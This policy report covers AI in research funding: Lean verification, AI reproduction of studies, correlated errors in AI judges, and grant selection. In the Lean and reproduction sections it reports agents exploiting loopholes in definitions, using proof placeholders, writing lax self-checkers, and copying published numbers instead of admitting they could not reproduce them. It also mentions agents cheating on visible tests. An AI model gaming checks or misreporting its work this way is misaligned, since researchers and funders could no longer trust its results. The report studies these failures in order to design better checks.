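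Writing out every step would be tedious, so authors use automated commands called tactics to fill in the routine ones. Whatever the tactics produce still has to pass Lean's kernel, a checking program small enough for people to inspect. Unless the kernel is faulty, it will reject an invalid proof, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Mo points out that once an idea is proved, it also doesn't matter how it arose. Neural networks once suggested conjectures about knots by a process nobody could follow, but mathematicians could rely on the conjectures after proving them.

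### What Lean leaves open

Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one its author had in mind. If "even" were defined as twice any number, instead of twice a whole number, 7 would be even because it is twice 3.5. Lean would still accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem would be worthless.

AI agents exploit such gaps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a group of agents whose work Lean accepted on 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs for containing a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. The placeholder is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. A bad definition doesn't appear in that list, so somebody has to read the definition itself.

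Honest authors make similar mistakes. A human reviewer of a formal proof about gases noticed that the class of functions in one theorem contained only the zero function. Even a correct statement can be narrower than people assume. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is about a fluid driven by a smooth outside force. The official prize problem includes that version, but most people who mention the problem mean a fluid with no such force. Comparing a statement with its intended meaning usually takes much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter.

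A checking program that agents write for themselves deserves less trust than Lean's kernel. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimisation at Purdue University, let agents choose their own research problems. The agents wrote one program to calculate limits on the best possible solution to an optimisation problem and another to check the calculations. They first reported certified results for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the results passed the audit. After repairs and a new run, the total was 203. None of the original limits turned out to be false, but many had lacked a valid justification.

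### From years to hours

Formal verification used to be too slow for most research. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but couldn't certify it. A formal version followed in 2014, after more than a decade of work. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help formalising one of his own theorems, which he wasn't completely sure about. Volunteers finished this project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, 19 months later.

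AI has since greatly reduced the time this takes. In January 2024 Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich began formalising a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out as they get larger. After 18 months they and their collaborators had made partial progress. Gauss, an AI agent built by the company Math Inc., then completed the proof in about three weeks in 2025. Gauss relied on outlines and guidance from human experts, so the total effort was more than three weeks' work.

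By the autumn of 2026, agents could find and formalise a major result within a week. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. The report is 166 pages long. In August, Anthropic had announced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. Its model proved that more than 66% of them do, when the previous best was about 42%, and the proof was soon formalised in Lean.

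Fast work can still be expensive. The Navier–Stokes run used about ten thousand agents and, by one outside estimate, would cost a customer several million dollars or more. But Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents, which also proved some of their results in Lean, ran on subscriptions costing $800 a month.

DARPA's expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics) programme set out in 2025 to build an AI co-author for mathematicians. It aims to break hard problems into useful smaller ones and to translate between ordinary mathematical writing and formal proof. Companies can now do much of the translation into formal proof. Translating formal proofs back into ordinary writing may be more valuable, because few people can learn much from thousands of lines of Lean. Scholze said that the long effort to formalise his theorem had taught him what made the proof work, but mathematicians don't gain that understanding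 when agents do the formalising in a 17-hour run.

### Re-running published analyses

Most research doesn't consist of proofs, but much of it depends on code that another group can rerun. Reproducing published results this way takes a lot of labour. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers.

In a randomised trial, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested whether AI could help researchers check published studies (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 2026). They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for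 coding errors and suggest further tests.

The human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. Human-only teams also found an average of 1.70 major errors, compared with 0.74 for AI-assisted teams and 0.23 for AI-led ones. The AI-led teams' main weakness was missing real errors, since they didn't raise noticeably more false alarms. More surprisingly, the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. They may have trusted the AI too much, but the trial wasn't designed to find out why.

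The models in that trial, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now very old. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93% of the results right and fully reproduced 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, fully reproduced 36%, often because it couldn't fix problems with missing software or file paths. Apart from a few deliberately impossible tasks, the test included only results that people had already reproduced, so these rates don't measure the reliability of social science.

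Ten of the 221 results couldn't be reproduced because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's rate of recognising it fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. Alizadeh and colleagues could also steer agents towards analyses that matched the published result by rewording the agents' instructions.

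*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by hiding the results. One AI system extracted a description of each paper's methods and removed the numbers. An agent that had never seen the paper or its code then wrote a new analysis of the original data. Across 48 papers, the three best agents got the direction of an effect right about 85% to 91% of the time. Most of the errors arose because the papers didn't describe their methods fully, which is useful for a journal to know. Writing new code is a stronger test than re-running the old code, because re-running repeats any mistakes in the original.

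The largest trial suggests that missing files are now a bigger obstacle than AI's limitations. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) sampled 384 papers from three leading political science journals. Claude managed the work and dealt with errors, while ordinary programs did the calculations and compared every coefficient with the published tables. The system fully reproduced 237 of the 251 papers with accessible data and code, or 94%. Across the whole sample, the estimated reproduction rate rose from 30% before the journals adopted transparency policies to 80% afterwards. The system compared only the size of each estimated effect, so a paper that misstated its uncertainty could still pass.

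### Searching for errors

A paper can be fully reproducible and still contain a wrong formula or a flawed argument. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for clear mistakes in 2,500 published papers on AI. One copy of the model listed possible errors, and another tried to remove false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, more than half of them in mathematics.

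The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 83%. To see what the system missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. Human reviewers have typically caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors in controlled trials, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. An AI checker doesn't have to be perfect to improve on peer review, though these results aren't directly comparable because the papers and errors were different.

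False alarms would still be a nuisance on a large scale. At the rates Bianchi and colleagues found, the system would raise about 0.8 per paper. If arXiv had applied it to the 40,363 papers submitted in September 2026, and they resembled the AI papers in the study, someone would have had to dismiss about 32,000 false alarms in a month. Sending each paper's list of possible mistakes to its authors before publication would be more practical, since they can usually recognise a false alarm quickly. Most of the confirmed mistakes were also minor, and an editor would care much more about the few that could change a conclusion.

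Running a calculation can reveal problems that reading alone does not. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 111 papers in computational physics. It raised substantive concerns about roughly 42% of them, although nobody had asked it to criticise them. It made 85 of its 88 criticisms only after running a calculation. A concern about a method may have a good answer, so not all of these papers were necessarily wrong.

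### Claims that need new data

Re-running code or reading a paper can't show that the original measurements were right. Suppose a laboratory reports that a drug kills cancer cells, but the cells it tested aren't the type it thinks they are. The data are real, the code works and the statistics are correct. An agent might notice something odd in the measurements, but if it doesn't, only a new test on the cells will reveal the mistake. New data are also needed to find out whether a result was a fluke and whether it applies to other patients.

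Agents can also misjudge the science in their own work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes projects in which agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably tell whether the results were scientifically correct. In one project, a rewrite cut the running time of a genetics tool from 1,610 seconds to 27. That project went well because the researchers could compare the new tool with the old one, whereas a new scientific claim often has no existing result to compare it with.

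DARPA's Scientific Feasibility programme, SciFy, aims to produce software that assesses whether a scientific claim is feasible and explains its reasoning. An agency could use these assessments to decide which claims to test first, but to trust them it would have to know how often they are right. If the software gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance of being true, about 70 should hold up when laboratories test them. The automated forecasts in SCORE, an earlier DARPA programme, were not consistently effective. Finding out whether newer forecasts are better requires running some of the experiments.

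Better AI therefore does little to reduce the cost of the most expensive checks. Reproducing a paper from its own data costs about $365 at leading economics journals, while replicating one with new data costs roughly $50,000. Even if AI made reproduction free, an agency paying for both checks would save less than 1%. Cheap reproduction is still a useful first step, because a finding that doesn't follow from its own data is rarely worth spending $50,000 to replicate.

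### Do AI checkers share the same blind spots?

Lean's kernel and a program that compares two tables don't use a language model, so they don't share a model's mistakes. Much of the remaining checking requires judgement, such as deciding whether a method suits the question or whether a formal statement matches the intended claim. The obvious way to automate this is to have several AI models review each result and trust the result if they agree. This works well if their mistakes are independent.

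Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested that assumption by asking models to pick the better of two answers. They measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, where 0 means their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they make exactly the same ones. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes contain about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. The results for 400 pairs of answers were:

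| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but a pair of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, two independent judges would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases, and two of these models in about 5%. The second model would therefore miss about 60% of the first one's errors, while an independent judge would miss 8%. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help much, because at a correlation of 0.56 even an unlimited number would be equivalent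 to only 1.8 independent judges.

The open-weight models added independence, but all eleven judges together were slightly less accurate than the best three, so a funder can't solve the problem just by adding weaker models to the panel. The measured correlation may be too high, because some of the shared "errors" could be mistakes in the answer key, as with the physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved correctly.

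Earlier studies had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their errors when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

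Asking a fresh copy of the same model to review a result is also risky because the copy may accept the model's own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, reports that they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when they didn't know it was their own. The errors that remain may also become harder to spot as models improve. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their wrong answers easy to reject, but stronger models do this less often.

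None of these studies tested models on whole research projects. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) comes closest, comparing AI and human assessments of papers on microbes and cancer. The models rated the strength of the evidence much as the experts did. But the models tended to list the same limitations as one another, while the experts' lists generally differed, so a second expert added more to the review than a second model.

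AI review can still be useful despite shared blind spots. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that agents found every known error in their agents' work, including major ones, before any person had looked at it. But they hadn't finished their own review, so they couldn't know how many errors the agents had missed.

### What funders should pay for

Shared formal libraries are a good use of public money, because anyone can build on a definition once experts have checked it. Mathematics has a large library, but most other sciences have almost nothing. Researchers have started to formalise parts of high-energy physics and two standard theories of how gases stick to surfaces. A formal proof can show that a prediction follows from such a theory, but experiments are still needed to test whether the theory describes a real surface.

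It makes sense to check older results that many people rely on first. The generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010 and was widely used before someone found a gap in its proof 13 years later. Researchers have since found a new proof and checked it in Lean. Ma's proposed blueprints for scientific papers are adapted from a tool that Lean projects use to split a long theorem into smaller claims, so that many people can work at once. Outside mathematics, a blueprint would make an argument easier to inspect but couldn't guarantee that it's correct.

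Agencies also need test sets of papers whose errors are already known. One example, *FLAWS* (2025), is designed to test whether AI can identify and locate an error in a paper. Such sets should include sound papers too, or a checker could score well by objecting to everything. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) criticises existing tests of AI replication for using only papers that hold up, since such tests can't show whether an agent would recognise one that doesn't. The failed replications that governments have already funded would be ideal material. Some of the papers should stay secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

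Independent checkers should differ from the systems they check in more than which company developed them. An agency could combine ordinary software, models from several developers and human experts, and hide the published results from any agent that tries to reproduce them. Brodeur and Barbarioli propose in *The Replication Engine* that AI agents check papers when they are published, before other scientists build on a mistake. This plan is sensible for papers with data and code, and the political science results are another reason for funders to require both.

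People still have to find out how reliable the AI checkers are. If experts examine 60 randomly chosen papers that AI reviewers have accepted and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the accepted papers contain one. At three working days per paper, the time Gusev and Bernal Neira assume for a review, this would take one expert about nine months. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 papers and about four years. A team could share the work but would have to repeat the audit when the models changed. Experts miss errors too, so the agency should plant known errors in the sample and count how many the experts catch.

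## How to choose projects when proposals are cheap to write

Funding agencies usually choose which teams to fund by comparing written proposals, which AI has made very easy to write. Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* describes a test by an Australian researcher, who gave a free OpenAI writing tool a grant scheme's criteria, some advice on good applications, and the title and aim of a real proposal that had failed. After about twenty more prompts, the tool produced a proposal that the researcher thought could win funding with a little polishing.

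### When applications double

Suppose an agency can afford 100 projects, receives 500 proposals and sends each one to three reviewers. It needs 1,500 reviews and funds one proposal in five. If the number of proposals doubles, it needs 3,000 reviews to fund the same number of projects, and the success rate falls to one in ten. The lower rate can then increase applications further, because scientists have to apply more often to keep the same chance of an award. At one in five, three independent applications give a scientist a 49% chance of at least one award. At one in ten, it takes six or seven applications to have about the same chance.

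Reviewers, like journal editors, can no longer treat good writing as a sign of good research. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies research funding, call this problem "quality compression". Rees explains in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) that AI improves the weakest proposals but not the best ones, so reviewers have more trouble telling excellent ideas from adequate ones.

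Reviewers weren't very good at choosing projects even before AI. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging several reviewers' scores helps. If individual scores have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two separate groups of *k* reviewers should have a correlation of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is 0.43 for groups of three and 0.71 for groups of ten. But an agency that receives twice as many proposals as before will struggle to find even three reviewers for each.

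### How much of the strain comes from AI

NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that applications for research project grants rose by 12.9% in a year, while the success rate fell by 29.6%. It would be easy to conclude that AI had swamped the agency, but NIH also made 20.5% fewer new awards. The last two rows of this table separate the two changes:

| | Applications | New awards | Success rate |
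|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55,418 | 10,265 | 18.5% |
| 2025 | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% |
| If only applications had changed | 62,592 | 10,265 | 16.4% |
| If only awards had changed | 55,418 | 8,161 | 14.7% |

Extra applications therefore explain about a third of the fall. NIH attributes the drop in awards partly to forward funding, which means paying for several years of a grant at the start, leaving less money for new grants that year. AI's share of the fall is probably less than a third, since scientists who fail to win a grant tend to apply again, which also adds applications.

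The increase is larger elsewhere. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 17% from 2022 to 2024 and by 57% from 2022 to 2025, which implies growth of about a third in 2025 alone. Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part, because the rise began soon after the launch of ChatGPT. But the rise ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Applicants to both can use the same AI tools, so other causes probably explain much of the difference. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, have risen by more than 80% in seven years, a period that began before ChatGPT's launch.

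The Marie Curie scores show the compression Rees describes. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of recent proposals scored below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The scores can't show whether the projects improved or only the writing did. Either way, panels must separate more proposals using smaller differences.

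### What AI-written proposals are like

The best evidence on the proposals themselves comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. Two large American universities gave them about 5,700 confidential NSF and NIH proposals, including rejected ones, which outsiders rarely see. They also studied about 131,000 public awards. They estimated how much of each abstract AI had written by comparing its word frequencies with those of abstracts from 2021 and of versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. AI use rose sharply from 2023, and the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and one with AI text in roughly 10% to 15% of sentences.

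Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same scientist. At NIH, those with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use, a big advantage when the agency funds 13% of applications. NIH awards with more AI text also led to about 5% more papers, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. At NSF, AI use made no detectable difference to funding or publications.

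Proposals with more AI text were also closer in subject to what the agency had funded the year before. Awards with high AI use ranked about five places out of 100 lower in distinctiveness at NSF, and about four lower at NIH. To test whether AI's writing style explained this, Qian and colleagues had AI rewrite old abstracts without changing the science. The abstracts' distinctiveness hardly changed, which suggests that the newer projects themselves were more conventional. However, scientists may use AI more when they propose routine work. The researchers do not claim that AI caused any of these differences, and the two universities they studied may not be typical.

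A drift of four or five places is small, but it could grow if reviewers use AI too. Rees fears that AI agents trained on the same past winners will end up writing and judging the proposals. The competition would then reward whoever best imitated earlier grants.

### Caps, interviews and track records

Since 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals* explains that NIH introduced the limit together with a rule on AI. A cap is easy to enforce and stops one person with an AI agent from submitting fifty proposals. It does much less if thousands of people each submit one more. At a 13% success rate, six independent applications would still give a scientist a 57% chance of an award, so most applicants have room to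 apply more. The 2025 figures can't show whether the cap works, because it took effect only five days before the financial year ended.

Under the accompanying rule, NIH won't treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work. Wilsdon and Rees call such bans "impossible to enforce" in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, and Rees says that AI-text detectors produce a huge number of false positives. A ban that honest scientists obey and others ignore would also give an advantage to those who ignore it.

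British funders more often limit applications per university than per individual. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, gives the example of a doctoral training competition in which each institution could lead only one application. UKRI plans to use such limits more. The limits reduce the agency's workload partly by moving it to universities, which must first hold their own competitions. Some universities have less experience of selection and may reject the better project.

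From October 2026, UKRI is also introducing interviews and other in-person checks for higher-risk awards. An applicant who doesn't understand an AI-written plan will find it hard to defend in conversation. But if NIH held half-hour interviews with three interviewers, it would need about 94,000 hours of interviewers' time a year to see every applicant, or about 24,000 to see two finalists for each award. Interviews also favour confident speakers of English, so they could undo some of the help AI has given scientists who write in a second language. UKRI cites promising trials for some of its other measures, but not for in-person checks.

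Rees and Wilsdon would rather give more weight to a research team's past work, judged in light of its career stage. The HHMI results give some support to funding people rather than projects, but AI has made track records easier to inflate by helping scientists write more papers. A funder would have to read a few of the papers instead of counting them.

Choosing projects by track record also protects people who are already successful. Kratsios reports that the average age of a new NIH principal investigator rose from 36 to 42 between 1980 and 2008. He also cites studies finding that when a star biomedical scientist dies unexpectedly, outsiders publish more in the star's field, and their papers are more likely to become highly cited. An agency that relied on past success would probably have kept funding the star's circle. It could reduce this problem by holding a separate competition for new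 applicants.

### Lotteries, golden tickets and fast grants

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the unsound proposals, perhaps fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots for the rest. This saves panels from arguing over differences they can't measure, and the draw can't favour famous universities. If Bulla and Mikula are right that the current system already resembles a lottery, an official draw would at least be quicker and more honest.

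However, once a proposal is good enough to enter a lottery, its author gains more by submitting another than by improving it. Anyone with an AI agent could submit many, so a lottery needs a cap on applications. A lottery would also be a poor choice where reviewers can identify the best projects, though no agency knows exactly where that is the case.

Golden tickets deal with a different weakness of panels. Suppose four reviewers score one proposal 10, 10, 3 and 3, and all give a second proposal 7. The second has the higher average, although two reviewers thought the first was exceptional. A golden ticket would let either of those two reviewers fund the first proposal anyway. A private foundation in Denmark uses this system and hides applicants' names and career histories from reviewers. Stone (2026) says in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that NSF will experiment with golden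 tickets too.

Golden tickets could help offset the drift towards conventional projects, but they don't reduce the number of proposals reviewers have to read. A reviewer might also use one to support a favourite theory or a friend, even when proposals are anonymous, because specialists can often guess who wrote them. Kratsios says golden tickets tend to attract better reviewers, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they lead to better research.

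Fast grants reduce the time spent on applying and deciding. Kratsios describes a privately funded American programme that made decisions in 48 hours, based on applications that took 30 minutes to prepare, without any significant loss of scientific quality. NSF is expanding its own short grants, which need only a few pages. Faster decisions would help most in fields where scientists wait a year for an answer. But an AI agent can fill in a 30-minute form in moments, so if anyone could apply repeatedly, the volume of applications would soon slow decisions down. The method suits small sums and a limited group of applicants, where a bad choice wastes little money.

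### Applicants and AI as reviewers

Under distributed review, everyone who applies also has to review some of the other proposals. The supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications, and people who apply often have to review often. UKRI intends to use distributed review for suitable competitions with many applicants, building on trials by two of its research councils. Applicants might mark down their rivals, but an agency can prevent this by having them review proposals from a separate pool with its own budget. It is harder to stop them from having an AI write their reviews, which would remove much of the deterrent to applying too often.

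Agencies can also use AI openly, and the lowest-risk use is administrative. RoRI's handbook *Funding by Algorithm* includes a case study of the Swiss National Science Foundation, which uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers. A bad match may waste one review, which is less harmful than a bad score that could end a project.

La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses three algorithms to find biomedical proposals with little chance of success. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that they flagged 122 of 714 applications in one round. Two human reviewers then reinstated 46, and the foundation rejected the other 76. This saved specialists from reading about 11% of the proposals. Of the 638 they did read, 34 (about 5%) won funding. If the software and the two reviewers had been no better than chance, about four of the 76 rejected proposals would have won funding.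 La Caixa could estimate how many such proposals it loses by sending a random sample of those rejected at this stage for full review.

A British case shows the risk of rejecting proposals without human checks. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a UKRI-supported network, had used AI to reject half the applications to a cybersecurity competition before any person saw them. After academics complained, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The second review made applicants wait longer.

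The evidence so far supports La Caixa's approach more than CRANE's. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* tested AI scores on 2,267 British applications and found them useful for an initial screening but too weak for final decisions. UKRI is planning a trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with reviewers' decisions. The trial will show whether AI can reproduce reviewers' decisions, but not whether it can choose good projects. If two reviewers often disagree about a proposal, agreeing with one of them is a low standard. A better trial would also compare the AI's scores with what the funded projects achieved.

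### Asking for fewer proposals

All these remedies still depend on many people applying. Under the ARPA model, a programme manager picks the teams and relies more on their own knowledge of the field than on how persuasive a proposal is. The manager can fund an idea that a review panel would disagree about. Kratsios credits DARPA with GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft.

A list of successes doesn't show how the agency compares with a panel with the same money. This funding model depends heavily on hiring excellent managers, and it works best when someone can state the goal in advance. Setting a goal doesn't by itself reduce the number of applications. The Genesis Mission published a list of national challenges and still drew more than 5,000 proposals. An agency gets fewer applications only if its managers seek out teams or screen short summaries before asking for full proposals.

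Giving one official more power also makes favouritism and political interference easier. Kratsios complains that officials use review panels to avoid blame, but panels can also protect scientists from officials. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress asked whether the White House was overriding NSF's decisions on awards. Kratsios denied that his office was involved in reviewing individual grants. An agency that gives its managers more discretion should publish their reasons for each award.

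Another way to get fewer proposals is to make each award bigger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed that the government fund 25 independent research organisations called X-Labs, at $10 million to $50 million a year each for seven years. Some would do open-ended basic science, some would build a missing dataset or tool, and some would pass the money on to promising early-stage projects. New teams could get $1 million to $3 million to prepare. No more than 70% of the labs could win a second term, so at least eight of the 25 would have to be replaced. IFP argues that DARPA and ARPA-H don't already do this, because they fund projects rather than support institutions for the long term.

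NSF launched a smaller version of IFP's plan in May 2026. USC (2026) puts the NSF program's budget at $1.5 billion over a decade, or $150 million a year, compared with $250 million to $1.25 billion a year for IFP's plan. NSF will pay up to $1.5 million for a team's preparatory phase and up to $50 million a year after that. It could fund three labs at a time at that maximum, or fifteen at $10 million a year each. NSF ties payments to milestones and concentrates on practical breakthroughs and technologies that others can build on. This is close to IFP's plan for labs that build tools, but it leaves out much of that plan's support for open-ended science.

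Because NSF makes so few awards, it can question the people behind each proposal, and it asks shortlisted teams to give oral presentations. But a mistake is expensive, since a lab that receives $50 million a year for seven years costs $350 million. Large awards don't suit every subject either. UKRI also plans larger and longer awards for government priorities, and Salmon quotes Hetan Shah, head of the British Academy, warning that "bigger isn't always better" in the humanities and social sciences.

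Prizes don't require proposals. Kratsios describes a $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight that led competing teams to spend hundreds of millions on research. In another competition, three students worked out how to read the Herculaneum scrolls, ancient papyri too fragile to open, before any established archaeologist did. Few panels would have picked those students. But teams have to find money before they can win, and the losers may duplicate one another's work. A government can make the money easier to find by paying teams as they reach milestones, or by promising to buy a technology once it exists.

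### Goals for AI agents

Payment for results suits AI agents especially well, because they do best with a stated target and a reliable score. In mathematics, an agency could publish a theorem in Lean and pay for the first valid proof. If experts wrote and checked the definitions beforehand, an agent couldn't win by changing them.

The entries must be cheap to check, since AI agents may produce thousands. If 1,000 teams claimed to have found a better battery material and each claim cost $50,000 to test, the tests would cost $50 million. The agency could screen the entries with a cheaper test, or require a deposit and refund it for serious entries. It should also keep some tests secret, because agents have cheated to pass tests they could see.

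The ARPA model fits goals that need both agents and laboratories, such as a new catalyst. A manager can change the target when agents find a loophole in it, which is difficult under the rules of a prize. X-Labs are better suited to building the instruments and data that agents lack. Panels and long grants to people remain useful for research where nobody can define success in advance, and agents are still poor at that kind of research.

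### When an agent proposes the research

Agencies will eventually receive a good proposal that an AI agent conceived as well as wrote. Rejecting it for that reason would waste the idea and encourage applicants to hide their use of AI. The agency could instead ask applicants to say how they used AI, as NSF already encourages, and require a named person to take responsibility for the project. That person should be able to explain the plan and have the laboratory, data or staff to carry it out. If an AI agent can produce such ideas for a few dollars, an agency could also generate a list of experiments itself and let laboratories compete to do them.

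A funding agency has to choose among AI agents' ideas, and a small test may be more informative than a longer proposal. Suppose 10% of the ideas are good but reviewers can't tell which. If the agency spends $10 million on ten projects at $1 million each, it will get one good project on average. It could instead spend $2 million on 100 pilot tests at $20,000 each. If the tests detect 80% of the good ideas and wrongly pass 5% of the bad ones, about 12 ideas will pass, and 64% of those will be good. The remaining $8 million would pay for eight projects, of which about five would be good.

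This works only if a cheap test gives useful information about the full project. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. An agency that relied entirely on pilots could make the same mistake, so agencies should keep some money for projects that are hard to test on a small scale.

### Letting agencies experiment on themselves

Nobody has good evidence on which of these methods picks the best research. Kratsios therefore wants every federal science agency to have a metascience unit that reports directly to its head and can run experiments on its grants. IFP's *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) reports that NSF has asked for money for one in its 2027 budget and that NIH is setting up an office with some of the same functions. Britain's Metascience Unit, which opened in 2024, has run a pilot that sped up decisions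 by three months.

IFP calculates that making federal research spending 5% more effective would be worth $10 billion a year. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows whether a metascience unit could achieve 5%, and it might have too little power to try. IFP says that many earlier evaluation offices spent too much of their time on compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* warns that problems with authority, funding and staffing could lead metascience units to do the same. Kratsios suggests giving each unit a budget to reward programmes that take part in experiments.

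NIH's new office could begin by testing whether panels choose better than chance. Reviewers would score a large group of proposals and remove the unsound ones. NIH would then divide the rest at random into two pools, let panels choose 300 projects from one, and draw 300 from the other by lot. The 600 awards would be about 7% of the number NIH made in 2025, and the existing grant budget could cover them. An AI model would also score every proposal, but no one involved in the decisions would see its scores.

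Five years later, independent scientists who didn't know how NIH had chosen each project would judge whether it had produced a result that others had confirmed or used. If 30% of the panels' projects succeeded and 20% of the lottery's did, an experiment of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lottery would have produced about 30 fewer useful results than the panels, but NIH would know that its panels were worth their time. Detecting a smaller difference would take more grants. The lottery would also fund many projects that a panel would have turned down, so NIH could check whether the reviewers' scores or the AI's had predicted which of them would succeed.

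## What private money will pay for, and whether public budgets should shrink or grow

A funding agency can waste money on an excellent project if a company would have paid for the same work. Economists use the word "additionality" for research that would not have happened without public money.

Suppose an agency has $10 million, enough to fund one of two proposals, each of which would produce $50 million in benefits. One team wants to test a protein that several drug companies are already considering as a target. The other wants to build an open dataset of chemical reactions, including failed ones. If there is a 90% chance that a company would soon test the protein anyway, funding the test adds $5 million in benefits on average, half of what it costs. If there is only a 10% chance that someone else would build and publish the dataset, funding it adds $45 million on average.

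Real grants are harder to judge. If the company would have tested the protein three years later without the grant, the grant brings treatment forward by three years. Public money can also attract private money instead of replacing it, as it did when the publicly funded Protein Data Bank made AlphaFold possible.

### What companies pay for

Companies pay most readily for discoveries they can sell. Recursion runs an automated laboratory to search for drugs, and Google DeepMind has opened its own laboratory. Some companies also pay for discoveries that don't lead to a product. OpenAI paid for the Navier–Stokes run and published the proof. Solving a famous problem is good publicity for an AI model, so a public agency probably adds little by paying for agents to work on the best-known open problems. It may add more by funding work on obscure problems that matter to engineers.

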